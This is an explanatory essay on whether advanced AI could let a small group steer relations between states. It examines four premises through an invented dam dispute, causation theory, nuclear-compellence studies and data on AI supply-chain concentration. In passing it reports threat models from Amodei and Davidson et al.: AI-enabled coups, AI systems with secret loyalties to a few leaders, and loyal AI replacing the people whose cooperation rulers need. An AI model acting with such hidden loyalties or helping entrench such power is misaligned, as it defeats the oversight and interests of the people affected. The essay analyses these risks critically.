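# Whether advanced AI would let a small group steer international politics

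## The claim, its terms and its four premises

States have no government above them, so whether two of them fight, trade or sign a treaty depends on what each can do to the other, what each can offer, and what their leaders and populations believe. Some researchers, officials and heads of technology companies argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would let the few people who decide what it does steer events between states. In November 2026 the United Nations' human rights chief warned that the governance of AI was almost mediaeval, with power in the hands of a few technology magnates, according to Digital Journal's *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (2026).

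Part of the reasoning is that large undertakings have so far needed many willing people. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the workforce of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon's at 1.5 million. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak information and engineers can resign. If AI systems did the work, a leader would no longer have to win such people over, and whoever had the best systems would gain most. Power is still spread out, though unevenly. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

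### Terms

Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including when others resist. They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Weber's wording is useful because a probability comes in degrees. A president who raises the chance of a favourable treaty from 40 to 50 per cent has some power over the treaty without controlling it.

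Power in this sense is about results, and causal factors help produce them. A causal factor is something, such as military force, supplies or public belief, that someone could deliberately change to alter the chance of a political outcome. A drought doesn't count, even though it may bring down a government, because nobody decides when it comes. The holder of a factor is the person, firm or state that decides how to use it, who may not be its owner. For example, shareholders own a chip company, but the holder of its chips is whoever can stop a shipment, perhaps the chief executive or a government with export controls.

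Some holders of advanced AI can shape a dispute without intervening in it. The political economist Susan Strange used the term "structural power" for the capacity to shape the frameworks within which others act. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies her idea to AI and locates this power in finance, supply chains, cloud platforms and technical standards, as well as in the ownership of models and data. A company that sets the terms on which foreign ministries may use its software has this kind of power, which an observer looking only for open threats would miss.

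A small group is a number of people small enough to act as one, from a single leader to a few dozen, and never a whole state or company. The literature often blurs this difference. When Stead and Hobbs write of a single actor or a small group of actors, an "actor" may be a government or a firm with thousands of staff. Other work specifies a number of people. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by a writer using the name nonplus (2026), gives a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure combines the writer's gut estimates with a simple model based on further gut estimates, so it reflects one person's degree of worry and is not a measurement.

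Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at most of the work that governments, armies and firms depend on. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, still places such systems in the future. In lectures published with Wiblin as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects much faster progress within a year or two, which could soon lead to billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything. A frontier model is one of the most capable models that exist at a given time. Most of the available evidence comes from frontier models, so applying it to advanced AI requires extrapolation. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI.

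### The argument

The argument has four premises.

1. A few factors that people can act on, among them force, wealth, supplies, beliefs and the quality of strategy, do much to decide what happens between states.
2. Advanced AI would supply those factors or govern how well they work.
3. Few people would hold that AI.
4. Those holders could turn the factors into the outcomes they want.

If all four are true, influence over international politics would concentrate in few hands.

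*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step towards human extinction does not automatically support the whole pathway, and the same applies here. Strong data on who makes chips, for instance, do not show whether the owner of the chips can get a neighbouring state to sign a treaty. Each added premise also lowers the chance that all of them hold. If each of the four had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all four together would have a chance of about 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The numbers are only an illustration, since each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and influence might still concentrate by another route if one failed.

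### Amodei's four tools

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the fullest recent statement of the claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The AI he describes is well above the threshold for advanced AI. It would be more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further, and he did not claim that the dangers he described were certain or even likely.

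He lists four tools that such an AI would put in a ruler's hands:

- Fully autonomous weapons. Powerful AI would control each of millions or billions of armed drones, and a still more powerful AI would coordinate them across the world. Such a force might defeat any army, and at home it could follow every citizen.
- Surveillance. The AI could probably break into any computer system, make sense of the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government.
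- Propaganda. An AI agent that got to know a person over months or years could shape that person's opinions. Amodei thinks that this could amount to brainwashing many people, perhaps most.
- Strategic decision-making. The AI would advise on diplomacy, war and economic policy as a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany in the nineteenth century. It could also work out the best use of the other three tools.

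Amodei writes that if one country's military owned all of this AI and other countries had nothing equivalent, it is hard to see how the others could defend themselves. He compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. Countermeasures, such as drones against drones and cyberdefence against cyberattack, would in his view work only with AI of comparable power. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter such an attacker, and he fears that a lead in AI could help the leader pull further ahead.

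The comparison with mice depends heavily on the premise that few would hold the AI. It assumes that one side has the technology and the other does not, without evidence that this will happen. If two states had similar systems, the four tools would give neither an advantage.

The tools also differ in how they affect foreign affairs. Amodei presents surveillance and propaganda mainly as ways for a ruler to repress their own population, and watching all its citizens does not by itself give a government an advantage over its neighbour. He also says the two together might be enough to take over countries without any clear moment of attack. His list leaves out wealth and supplies, which matter in many disputes between states. He discusses both elsewhere in the essay, treating wealth as an economic risk and arguing that democracies should refuse to sell chips to China.

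Amodei has a reason to exaggerate what AI can do, because his company sells it. The company also provides AI systems to defence and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied democracies, and would face weaker Chinese competition if the ban on chip sales that he recommends came about. However, he names AI companies as a danger, fourth after three groups of governments, even though he calls this "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company. His interests don't refute his argument, but his essay is best read as a well-placed insider's expectation, and the support for each premise has to come from elsewhere.

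### Extreme concentration and lesser influence

Stead and Hobbs describe a more drastic outcome than the four premises require. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, under a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The definition has three components, and they give mechanisms for each.

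The actor must acquire power, and one way is through unequal access to the best models. A laboratory may build a lead gradually, or a gap may open quickly through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Someone may also hack the systems or seize them by law or force, which would transfer the advantage at once. Unequal access to compute is another route. An actor may also gain more than others from the same AI because of what it already has, as a government with a large security service would.

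The actor must then use this power to disempower the majority. Stead and Hobbs distinguish political means, such as staging coups and capturing public bodies; economic means, such as displacing paid labour; coercive means, up to military superiority that cancels other states' deterrents; and control over what people know and believe.

Finally, the new order must become entrenched. Rulers have historically depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them, and ordinary people have had leverage because the state needed their work, military service and cooperation. Loyal AI systems could replace both groups in these roles. A lasting lead in AI could also protect the regime against foreign rivals, and society might become too dependent on the systems to switch them off.

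Influence can concentrate without all of this. The head of an AI company might suspend a foreign government's access to its models for a week during trade talks and win a concession, only for the government to find another supplier by the following year. He would have acquired power and used it, but the people of both countries would still vote and earn wages. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar described something closer to the extreme case, in which elections continue and voters grow wealthier while a small group of oligarchs decides American foreign policy behind the scenes and shapes what the public believes. The majority has lost its say in this scenario, although nobody has openly seized power.

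80,000 Hours points out that even a group that openly took over one government would not yet make all the important decisions, because no single institution makes them today. The four premises lead only to the conclusion that a small group's choices would strongly affect what happens between states for as long as its advantage lasts, not that the group would rule permanently. Evidence that the advantage would be temporary therefore counts against permanent rule but leaves much of the argument intact.

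### A dispute over a river

An invented case shows how each premise could hold or fail. Norland lies upstream of Sudria and plans a dam. Sudria's farms need the water, and its government demands compensation. Norland's president and her five advisers want Sudria to accept the dam and drop the demand. A Norlandic company has the most capable AI in the world, and the president can tell the company what to do with it.

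The first premise holds if factors that somebody can control do much to decide whether Sudria gives way. Such factors include the aircraft on each side, Sudria's electricity imports, its voters' opinion of the dam and the skill of its negotiators. The premise fails if the president could control all of these factors and still make little difference, because the result depends mostly on accidents such as a drought in the month of the talks or a scandal that breaks up Sudria's coalition. The next section, on holding a cause and controlling a result, examines this premise. The later section on foresight and strategy does too, because accidents that nobody can foresee are hard to plan around.

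Advanced AI might fly Norland's drones, find weaknesses in the software of Sudria's power grid, write a separate message to every Sudrian voter and draft the president's negotiating plan. Sudria's hospitals might run on the Norlandic company's models, which the president could then withhold. The second premise is true to the extent that such things matter. It is false if the dispute depends on something AI does little to provide, such as mountain passes or the readiness of Sudrian farmers to strike, or if better AI soon stops bringing gains. 80,000 Hours allows that the limit on abilities such as persuasion may be quite low. The evidence differs from factor to factor, so supplies, persuasion, strategic advice and military force each have their own section.

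The third premise, that few would hold the AI, could fail in Sudria or in Norland. Sudria might rent a similar system from a third country, or run an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can use it. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that competition between companies already makes a monopoly less likely and that open-weight models reduce the chance further. But Sudria would still need chips, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which measures every layer of the AI supply chain on one index, finds that concentration rises upstream from the models. Sudria could therefore have many models to choose from but hardly any choice of hardware to run them on. In Norland, the president might need the consent of parliament, the courts or the company's board, in which case no small group would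 hold the AI even if few states did. Market data on chips, compute and models help show whether the premise holds now, and evidence on whether a small lead would grow into a lasting one helps show whether it would hold in the future.

Sudria will also respond, and the fourth premise depends on how much of the effect of Norland's actions remains after it does. Suppose Sudria initially has a 30 per cent chance of accepting the dam without compensation, and Norland's first threats raise that to 70 per cent. Sudria then signs a defence pact with a neighbour and moves its hospitals to another supplier. Its voters learn where the messages came from and turn against any deal, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. The president's control of the outcome is the change in its probability that she can bring about after others have responded. Here it is 10 percentage points, compared with the 40-point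 rise before Sudria responded.

The sections on supplies, persuasion, strategic advice and force test both the second premise and this fourth one, but the two need different evidence. An experiment in which a model changes people's minds in one conversation shows that AI can influence beliefs. Showing that the AI's holder can get a treaty signed would also require evidence of what the other government told the same people afterwards.

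Suppose, finally, that Sudria gives way. If Norland's parliament set the policy, a state has won a dispute with the help of better technology, as states have done before. The argument's conclusion is true of Norland only if the choice was up to the president and her five advisers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, name three conditions that would make a takeover by so few people easier: AI systems loyal only to an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. How likely these conditions are and how small the controlling group could become are separate questions from how much power Norland has over Sudria.

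## Why holding a cause is not the same as controlling the result

Norland's president could withdraw the AI models that Sudria's hospitals run on, but Sudria might still refuse the dam. Testing the fourth premise therefore requires a way to calculate what a holder gets by using a factor, and a record of how earlier holders of exceptional factors fared.

### Causes as things that someone could change

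The idea of a causal factor comes from the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail. On this account, X causes Y if setting X to a different value would change Y or the chance of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose low reading often precedes a storm because low atmospheric pressure produces both. Moving the needle by hand would not bring on a storm, so the reading does not cause storms even though it predicts them.

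The same mistake is easy to make about states. A country with the best AI probably also has money, allies and capable officials, and any of these may explain why its treaties are adopted. To find out what the AI contributes, an analyst would have to change only the AI.

Woodward sets four conditions for such a change, which he calls an intervention:

- The intervention alone must fix the value of X.
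- It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as when patients in a drug trial recover because treatment raises their hopes and the drug itself does nothing.
- It must not result from something that also affects Y separately.
- It must leave the other causes of Y as they were, except for those on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

Political events rarely meet all four conditions. For example, governments often threaten a neighbour because they think it is weak, and a weak neighbour is more likely to give way even without the threat, which breaks the third condition.

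The exception in the fourth condition matters for the argument about AI. If Norland's threat leads an ally to aid Sudria, that aid is part of how the threat affects the outcome. The threat's whole effect therefore includes the ally's response. Leaving that response out gives the effect the threat would have if nobody answered it, which is usually larger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the causal effect of X on Y as the difference between the value Y would take if an intervention set X one way and the value Y would take if an intervention set X another way, in the same background circumstances. Where chance plays a part, the difference is between expected values. An effect therefore depends on the circumstances. For example, a threat that sways an isolated government may have no effect on one with strong allies.

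Omissions count as causes too. A gardener who does not water a plant causes its death, because watering it would have kept it alive. By the same reasoning, a company that declines to renew a foreign ministry's access to a model causes whatever follows from the loss. Under some rival theories, omissions are not causes, because causation requires a continuous physical process from cause to effect.

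### Control over resources, actors and outcomes

In *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations*, Jeffrey Hart (1976) distinguished control over resources, control over actors, and control over events and outcomes. A scholar who measures resources would count Norland's aircraft and data centres. One who measures control over actors would ask whether Norland can make Sudria's government do something it would not otherwise do. One who measures control over events and outcomes would ask whether Norland gets its dam and pays no compensation.

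Norland could have one kind of control without the others. It might have far more aircraft than Sudria, and Sudria could still refuse its demands. It might bully Sudria's government into signing, only for Sudria's parliament to reject the treaty. Hart argued for measuring control over outcomes, partly because he thought only this approach takes account of interdependence and collective action. His notes give the example of OPEC, the organisation of oil exporters, where adding up each country's oil would not show what the members can do together. A member that raises its price alone loses customers to cheaper exporters, but members acting together can raise the price for everyone.

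Hart also listed targets of economic sanctions that found new trading partners. Iceland moved trade from Britain to the Soviet Union in 1953, Cuba from the United States to the Soviet Union in 1959 and 1960, and Albania from the Soviet Union to China in 1961. Rhodesia absorbed a steep fall in trade from 1966 to 1968 and still resisted pressure to give its black population equal treatment. In each case the state applying the sanctions controlled something the target wanted, but the target's response made that control less useful.

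In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), David Baldwin asked why apparently strong states so often fail to get their way, as the United States had in Vietnam. He preferred to blame analysts for assuming that means which work in one dispute will work in another, rather than accept the common explanation that these states had the means but lacked the skill or will to use them. He compared such a state to a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Nuclear-armed aircraft may help to deter a nuclear attack, but they were of little use for rescuing the USS Pueblo, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Baldwin argued that calling something a power resource requires specifying who is trying to get whom to do what.

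A resource can even become a liability. Baldwin pointed out that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would surely lose. Political resources are also hard to exchange. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a government can't trade its nuclear deterrent for leadership of the developing world.

Advanced AI might be an exception, or at least more versatile than the resources Baldwin had in mind. He expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to be useful in most situations, and AI would supply information and save time in almost any dispute. Someone who lacked skill in using power, a failing Baldwin thought analysts overrated, could also ask Amodei's "virtual Bismarck" for advice. Baldwin treated the poor convertibility of power as a working assumption, partly because other scholars exaggerated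 how easily it converts.

A versatile system can still be a liability. If Sudria's voters traced the messages back to Norland, the system would have ruined the negotiating plan it drafted for Norland.

### A measure of control

Control of an outcome can now be written as a difference between two probabilities:

**Control = P(outcome if the holder uses the factor, after others respond) − P(outcome if the holder does not use it)**

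In an invented dispute, a target concedes with probability 0.30 without pressure and 0.60 under pressure. Half the time, rivals bring the probability back to 0.30, perhaps by lending the target money or selling it a substitute. The holder does not know beforehand whether they will succeed, so the probability of a concession after pressure is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45. The holder's control is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, half the effect pressure would have if rivals did not respond. If pressure instead united the target's political parties and lowered the probability to 0.20, control would be −0.10 and the holder would do better not to apply pressure.

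Raising the chance of concession by 0.15, from 0.30 to 0.45, makes little difference in a single dispute. The target still refuses more often than it concedes. If it concedes, there is a two-in-three chance that it would have done so without the pressure (0.30 out of 0.45), assuming that pressure never makes a willing target refuse.

If the holder has 20 such disputes, all independent, it can expect 20 × 0.30 = 6 concessions without pressure and 20 × 0.45 = 9 with it. With pressure, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is √(20 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 2.2. Totals from 7 to 11 would be unremarkable, and the holder has about a 13 per cent chance of getting 6 or fewer, no more than it could have expected without pressure. Over 200 disputes, the expected number would rise from 60 to 90 with a standard deviation of only about 7, so the effect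 would be plain in the total, even though no single concession would be assured.

A small group could therefore greatly influence international politics as a whole while having only weak control over any one event. AI makes this more plausible because it might let a few people run hundreds of disputes at once, which today takes a large foreign ministry.

The calculation depends on the disputes being independent. Suppose rivals look for one countermeasure, which has an even chance of working in all 20 disputes or in none. The holder still wins 9 concessions on average, but the total is now likely to be near 6 or near 12, and the standard deviation rises to about 3.7. Adding more disputes would not average out this shared risk. Something like this could happen if every target could switch to the same open-weight model. The total also doesn't measure importance, and 9 fishing agreements are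 a poor substitute for one peace treaty the holder badly needs.

Plans with several necessary steps are also fragile, because they fail if any step fails. Suppose Norland plans to split Sudria's coalition, win over its voters, detach its main ally and then get a signature. If all four steps are necessary, and each independently succeeds with probability 0.8, the plan succeeds with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. To reach 0.8 overall, Norland would need a probability of almost 0.95 at every step.

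Fallbacks help a great deal. A second, equally good and independent attempt at each step would raise the probability per step to 0.96 and the plan's chance of success to about 85 per cent. In practice the second attempt would rarely be as good, because Sudria would have seen the first. Norland would also have to estimate all these chances in advance, which is difficult given the limits of political forecasting.

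### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. The decision to use them lay with President Harry Truman alone. Few historical cases come closer to a small group holding sole control of an overwhelming cause.

Japan surrendered within days of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the Soviet Union's entry into the Pacific war. After that, Truman's government wanted freely elected governments in Eastern Europe and international control of atomic energy on American terms. It also wanted to keep the Western position in Berlin and to stop the Soviet Union from expanding into Iran, Turkey and Western Europe.

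The American atomic bomb did little to change what the Soviet Union was already doing. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more accommodating at the London conference in September 1945. Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov joked about it and did not give way over Romania and Bulgaria. The conference ended without agreement. In 1946 Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. Communists consolidated their rule across Eastern Europe and took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

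The United States had more success keeping what it and its friends already had. Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946, and Moscow stopped pressing Turkey for a share in the defence of the Turkish Straits. When the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, although those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. West Berlin held out until the blockade ended in May 1949 because American and British aircraft flew in food and coal, so it is hard to credit the bomb with the result.

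The monopoly brought modest returns partly because the arsenal was smaller than it looked. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and far fewer before that, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The bomb was also too destructive to be a credible threat in most disputes. It was hard to believe that Truman would destroy Moscow over an election in Bulgaria. Stalin belittled the weapon in public but gave his own bomb project the highest priority from August 1945. Spies inside the American project helped the Soviet effort, and the monopoly ended after four years.

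None of this measures how much control the bomb gave the United States, because nobody knows what Stalin would have done if the Americans had not had it. He might have gone further in Berlin or Iran, in which case the bomb deterred him without leaving evidence that it had. The failures in Eastern Europe are easier to interpret, because the United States wanted a definite change there and did not get it, even though no rival could match its technical lead at the time.

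### A study of 210 threats

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied compellence (making another state change its behaviour, as opposed to deterring it from acting) to see whether such failures were typical. They concluded that nuclear weapons are poor tools for it. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, describes the study in more detail.

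Sechser and Fuhrmann's data cover 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a material change and threatened force if refused. Some threats came from several states, so there are 242 pairs of a challenger and a target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. They counted a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

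| Comparison | Success rate with the nuclear advantage | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger has nuclear weapons and target does not | 16% | 33% |
| Challenger has nuclear weapons, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| Challenger has nuclear weapons, target does not, other factors held constant | 24% | 40% |

Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded only ten times. The lower half of the table comes from a statistical model that adjusts for conventional forces, the stakes, past conflict between the two states and shows of force during the crisis. In that model, the 12-point gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers is not statistically significant. The study found no sign that nuclear weapons help a challenger, but it did not show that they hurt. The result changed little when Sechser and Fuhrmann counted warheads, accepted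 partial compliance as success, allowed for limited fighting or left out the years before 1945.

They offer three explanations, which also fit the monopoly years. Nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing things, and an attack could destroy the territory in dispute. Carrying out a nuclear threat would isolate the challenger and lead other states to ally against it. And the challenger's survival is seldom at stake, so the target doubts that the challenger would accept these consequences.

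Nobody assigned nuclear weapons at random to the states Sechser and Fuhrmann studied, so comparing those states may not show the weapons' effect. If nuclear states saved their threats for the hardest cases, a low success rate could hide a real advantage. *Standoffs* acknowledges that only a controlled experiment could settle the matter and reports some indirect checks. Only 51 per cent of the nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, usually the most important issues, compared with 72 per cent for other challengers. Many failed threats demanded concessions that would have done the target little harm, such as Iran's release of the American embassy hostages it took in 1979. A model that estimated both which states make threats and whose threats succeed gave similar results.

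These checks cannot rule out every bias. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the book, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley objected that ambitious states and states in dangerous surroundings are more likely to build nuclear weapons. He also questioned the study's method for deciding which side is the challenger, citing the Cuban missile crisis as an example.

The study's measure of success is also narrower than control of an outcome. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, so the data record a failed threat. A coalition led by the United States then drove Iraq out by force, and the Americans got the outcome they had demanded. The coalition used conventional weapons, so the case is not evidence that nuclear weapons are effective. It does show that the study measures only what a factor achieves as a threat, while the autonomous weapons that Amodei describes could also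 fight.

Success rates also don't measure the size of the demand. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives an example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of what is in dispute and weak states demand 30 per cent. If each group succeeds half the time, the strong states still gain three times as much.

### The reply that superiority helps

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) reached the opposite conclusion. Using 52 observations of pairs of states in nuclear crises, he found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He argues that this side expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one, and its opponent backs down first. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later book chapter based on a data set of the same size, reports that states with the larger arsenal were over ten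 times more likely to achieve their basic goals than states with the smaller one.

In a blog debate about the two studies, Kroenig (2013) called Sechser and Fuhrmann's results "bizarre" because some of their models suggest that weaker states coerce more successfully than stronger ones. He took this as a sign of faulty data. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that weak states often have good reasons to resist, such as building a reputation for toughness. They added that conventional strength did not predict the winner in Kroenig's study either.

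Sechser and Fuhrmann's objections to Kroenig's data are more damaging. His 52 observations come from only 20 crises, because he split each crisis into pairs of opposing states and counted each pair twice, once from each side. He also compared the arsenals within each pair without counting allies' weapons. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union prevailed although the United States had more nuclear weapons, which ought to count against his theory. But the crisis also produced four observations in the theory's favour, because the Soviet Union had more weapons than Britain or France. When Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for alliances, the effect of nuclear superiority disappeared.

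Their own data also count some events more than once. The 1998 threat against Serbia over Kosovo, for instance, appears as a separate failure for the United States, Britain and France. They report that keeping only the main challenger for each threat left their findings largely unchanged.

In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack mattered more than its size. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases, since the answer depended on the choice of statistical model. On present evidence, nuclear superiority seems unlikely to give a very large and general advantage, but it could still give a modest one, or one limited to certain kinds of crisis. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) favours the last possibility, arguing that nuclear crises follow different logics,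 so studies that select or code them differently will disagree.

*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser, 2026) separates crises that a state could have avoided from those that took the target by surprise. A state that knows it is outmatched will usually stay out of an avoidable crisis, so the states that enter one tend to be evenly matched, and the signals they exchange during it decide the result. A target taken by surprise had no chance to stay out, so a large nuclear advantage should help the challenger. Downes and Glaser's 2024 working paper, *Compelling with the Bomb*, puts the overall success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent.

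If their reasoning carries over to AI, much depends on whether Sudria knows how capable Norland's AI is. If it knew, it might settle the dam dispute early or arrange help in advance, and Norland's AI would have influenced events without winning an open confrontation. A secret lead would be more useful in a confrontation, because Sudria would enter the dispute without taking it into account. But once Norland had won that way, other governments would know about its AI and could prepare before the next dispute.

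## How concentrated AI is today: chips, computing power and models

The third premise is that few people would hold advanced AI. Market data test this only indirectly, because they cover today's AI and count firms and states, each of which may include many people with a say. The data do show how many other suppliers a government in Sudria's position could turn to if Norland cut it off.

### The concentration index

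Economists often measure how few sellers dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or concentration index, which is the sum of the sellers' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten sellers with 10 per cent each score 1,000. A seller with 83 per cent of a market adds 83², or 6,889 points, on its own. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score, so 6,889 corresponds to about one and a half sellers. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

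*Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by one economist with data up to July 2026, calculates the index for layers of the AI supply chain using figures from official statistics, industry bodies and market analysts. It adds up the squared shares of the participants each source names and leaves out small participants reported only as a combined total, so each index is a minimum. The paper also grades its figures by reliability. For example, gallium output comes from official statistics, while the cloud figure uses revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity.

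The paper concludes that concentration rises upstream, towards the raw inputs. The index is about 1,150 for the use of models and 1,410 for cloud computing, but 4,174 for the fast memory beside AI chips, 8,100 for advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory) and 10,000 for the machines that print the finest circuits. Gallium, a metal used in chips, scores 9,804.

Concentration rises less steadily upstream than that conclusion suggests. Copper mining is further upstream than any chip but scores only 1,206 on the index, below cloud computing. The paper also counts firms in most of the model and chip layers but countries in the mineral layers, and grouping firms into countries raises the index.

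### Chips

The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Other chip-making equipment is less concentrated, with five firms holding 70 per cent of the market. Three firms sell 74 per cent of chip-design software, a market with a concentration index of 2,030. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the fast memory.

Stead and Hobbs write that TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other companies, manufactures around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. *Artificial Intelligence* gives similar figures for two different things, reporting that Taiwan makes 92 per cent of leading-edge processors and that TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging. The paper presents its chip shares as 2025 data but attributes the 92 per cent to a 2021 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and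 Emerging Technology. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so its share is no longer the same as Taiwan's. The 92 per cent figure is probably out of date, though TSMC's dominance is not in doubt.

Stead and Hobbs also put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 per cent by value in the first quarter of 2026. Its share of computing power is smaller. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* reports estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that Nvidia accounted for 62.5 per cent of the computing power the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, Google for 25.4, Amazon for 4.6, AMD for 4.1 and China's Huawei for 3.2. The squares of these shares, a standard measure of market concentration, add up to about 4,600, compared with 5,000 for a market split equally between two sellers.

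Part of the gap between 83 and 62.5 per cent probably comes from prices. The higher figure may come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that estimates spending as well as computing power. It values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit, but values Google's at what Google pays its suppliers. That makes Nvidia's share of spending larger than its share of computing power. Computing power is the better measure for the third premise, because it limits how much AI anyone can run.

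Nvidia's biggest customers have some power over it too. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in one quarter, while designing chips to replace Nvidia's. Amazon's chief executive told analysts in July that the company's chip business would bring in more than $25 billion a year as a separate business, according to Mint's *Nvidia's trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. Switching is slow and costly, partly because developers have written so much code for Nvidia's software. TSMC also makes many of the alternative chips, so a customer that leaves Nvidia may still depend on TSMC.

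### Computing power

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Meta alone owned roughly 10 per cent, which leaves about 60 per cent for the other four and less than that for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Stead and Hobbs mistakenly say that these three control over two-thirds, possibly because Epoch AI has also put the five companies' share at about two-thirds.

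Google is the largest owner of AI compute, with about 25 per cent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That share adds 625 points to the index. If the other four companies divided their 46 per cent equally, they would add about 530, so the index for compute ownership is at least about 1,150. Firms that buy chips are far less concentrated than firms that design them.

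The companies that own AI chips often do not decide what the chips are used for. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Cloud companies own virtually all of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. By May 2026 Anthropic had also agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a competitor. A developer that rents computing power chooses what to run on it, but the owner can decline to renew the lease. Each has only partial control, so a small group that wanted full control would need both the developer and the owner.

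Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably ran smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose posts and ads on social media.

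That share may grow. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 per cent of the total, and their computing power quadrupled each year while the total tripled, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and more than 80 per cent after five (0.20 × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 0.84). Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. Two companies that used most of the world's compute could no longer grow much faster than the total, and spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

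### Models and applications

The index of 1,150 for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to the model of their choice. In July 2026 the largest provider had a 19 per cent share and every other provider had less than 16 per cent. OpenRouter's data exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so they probably understate the share of the companies with the most popular products.

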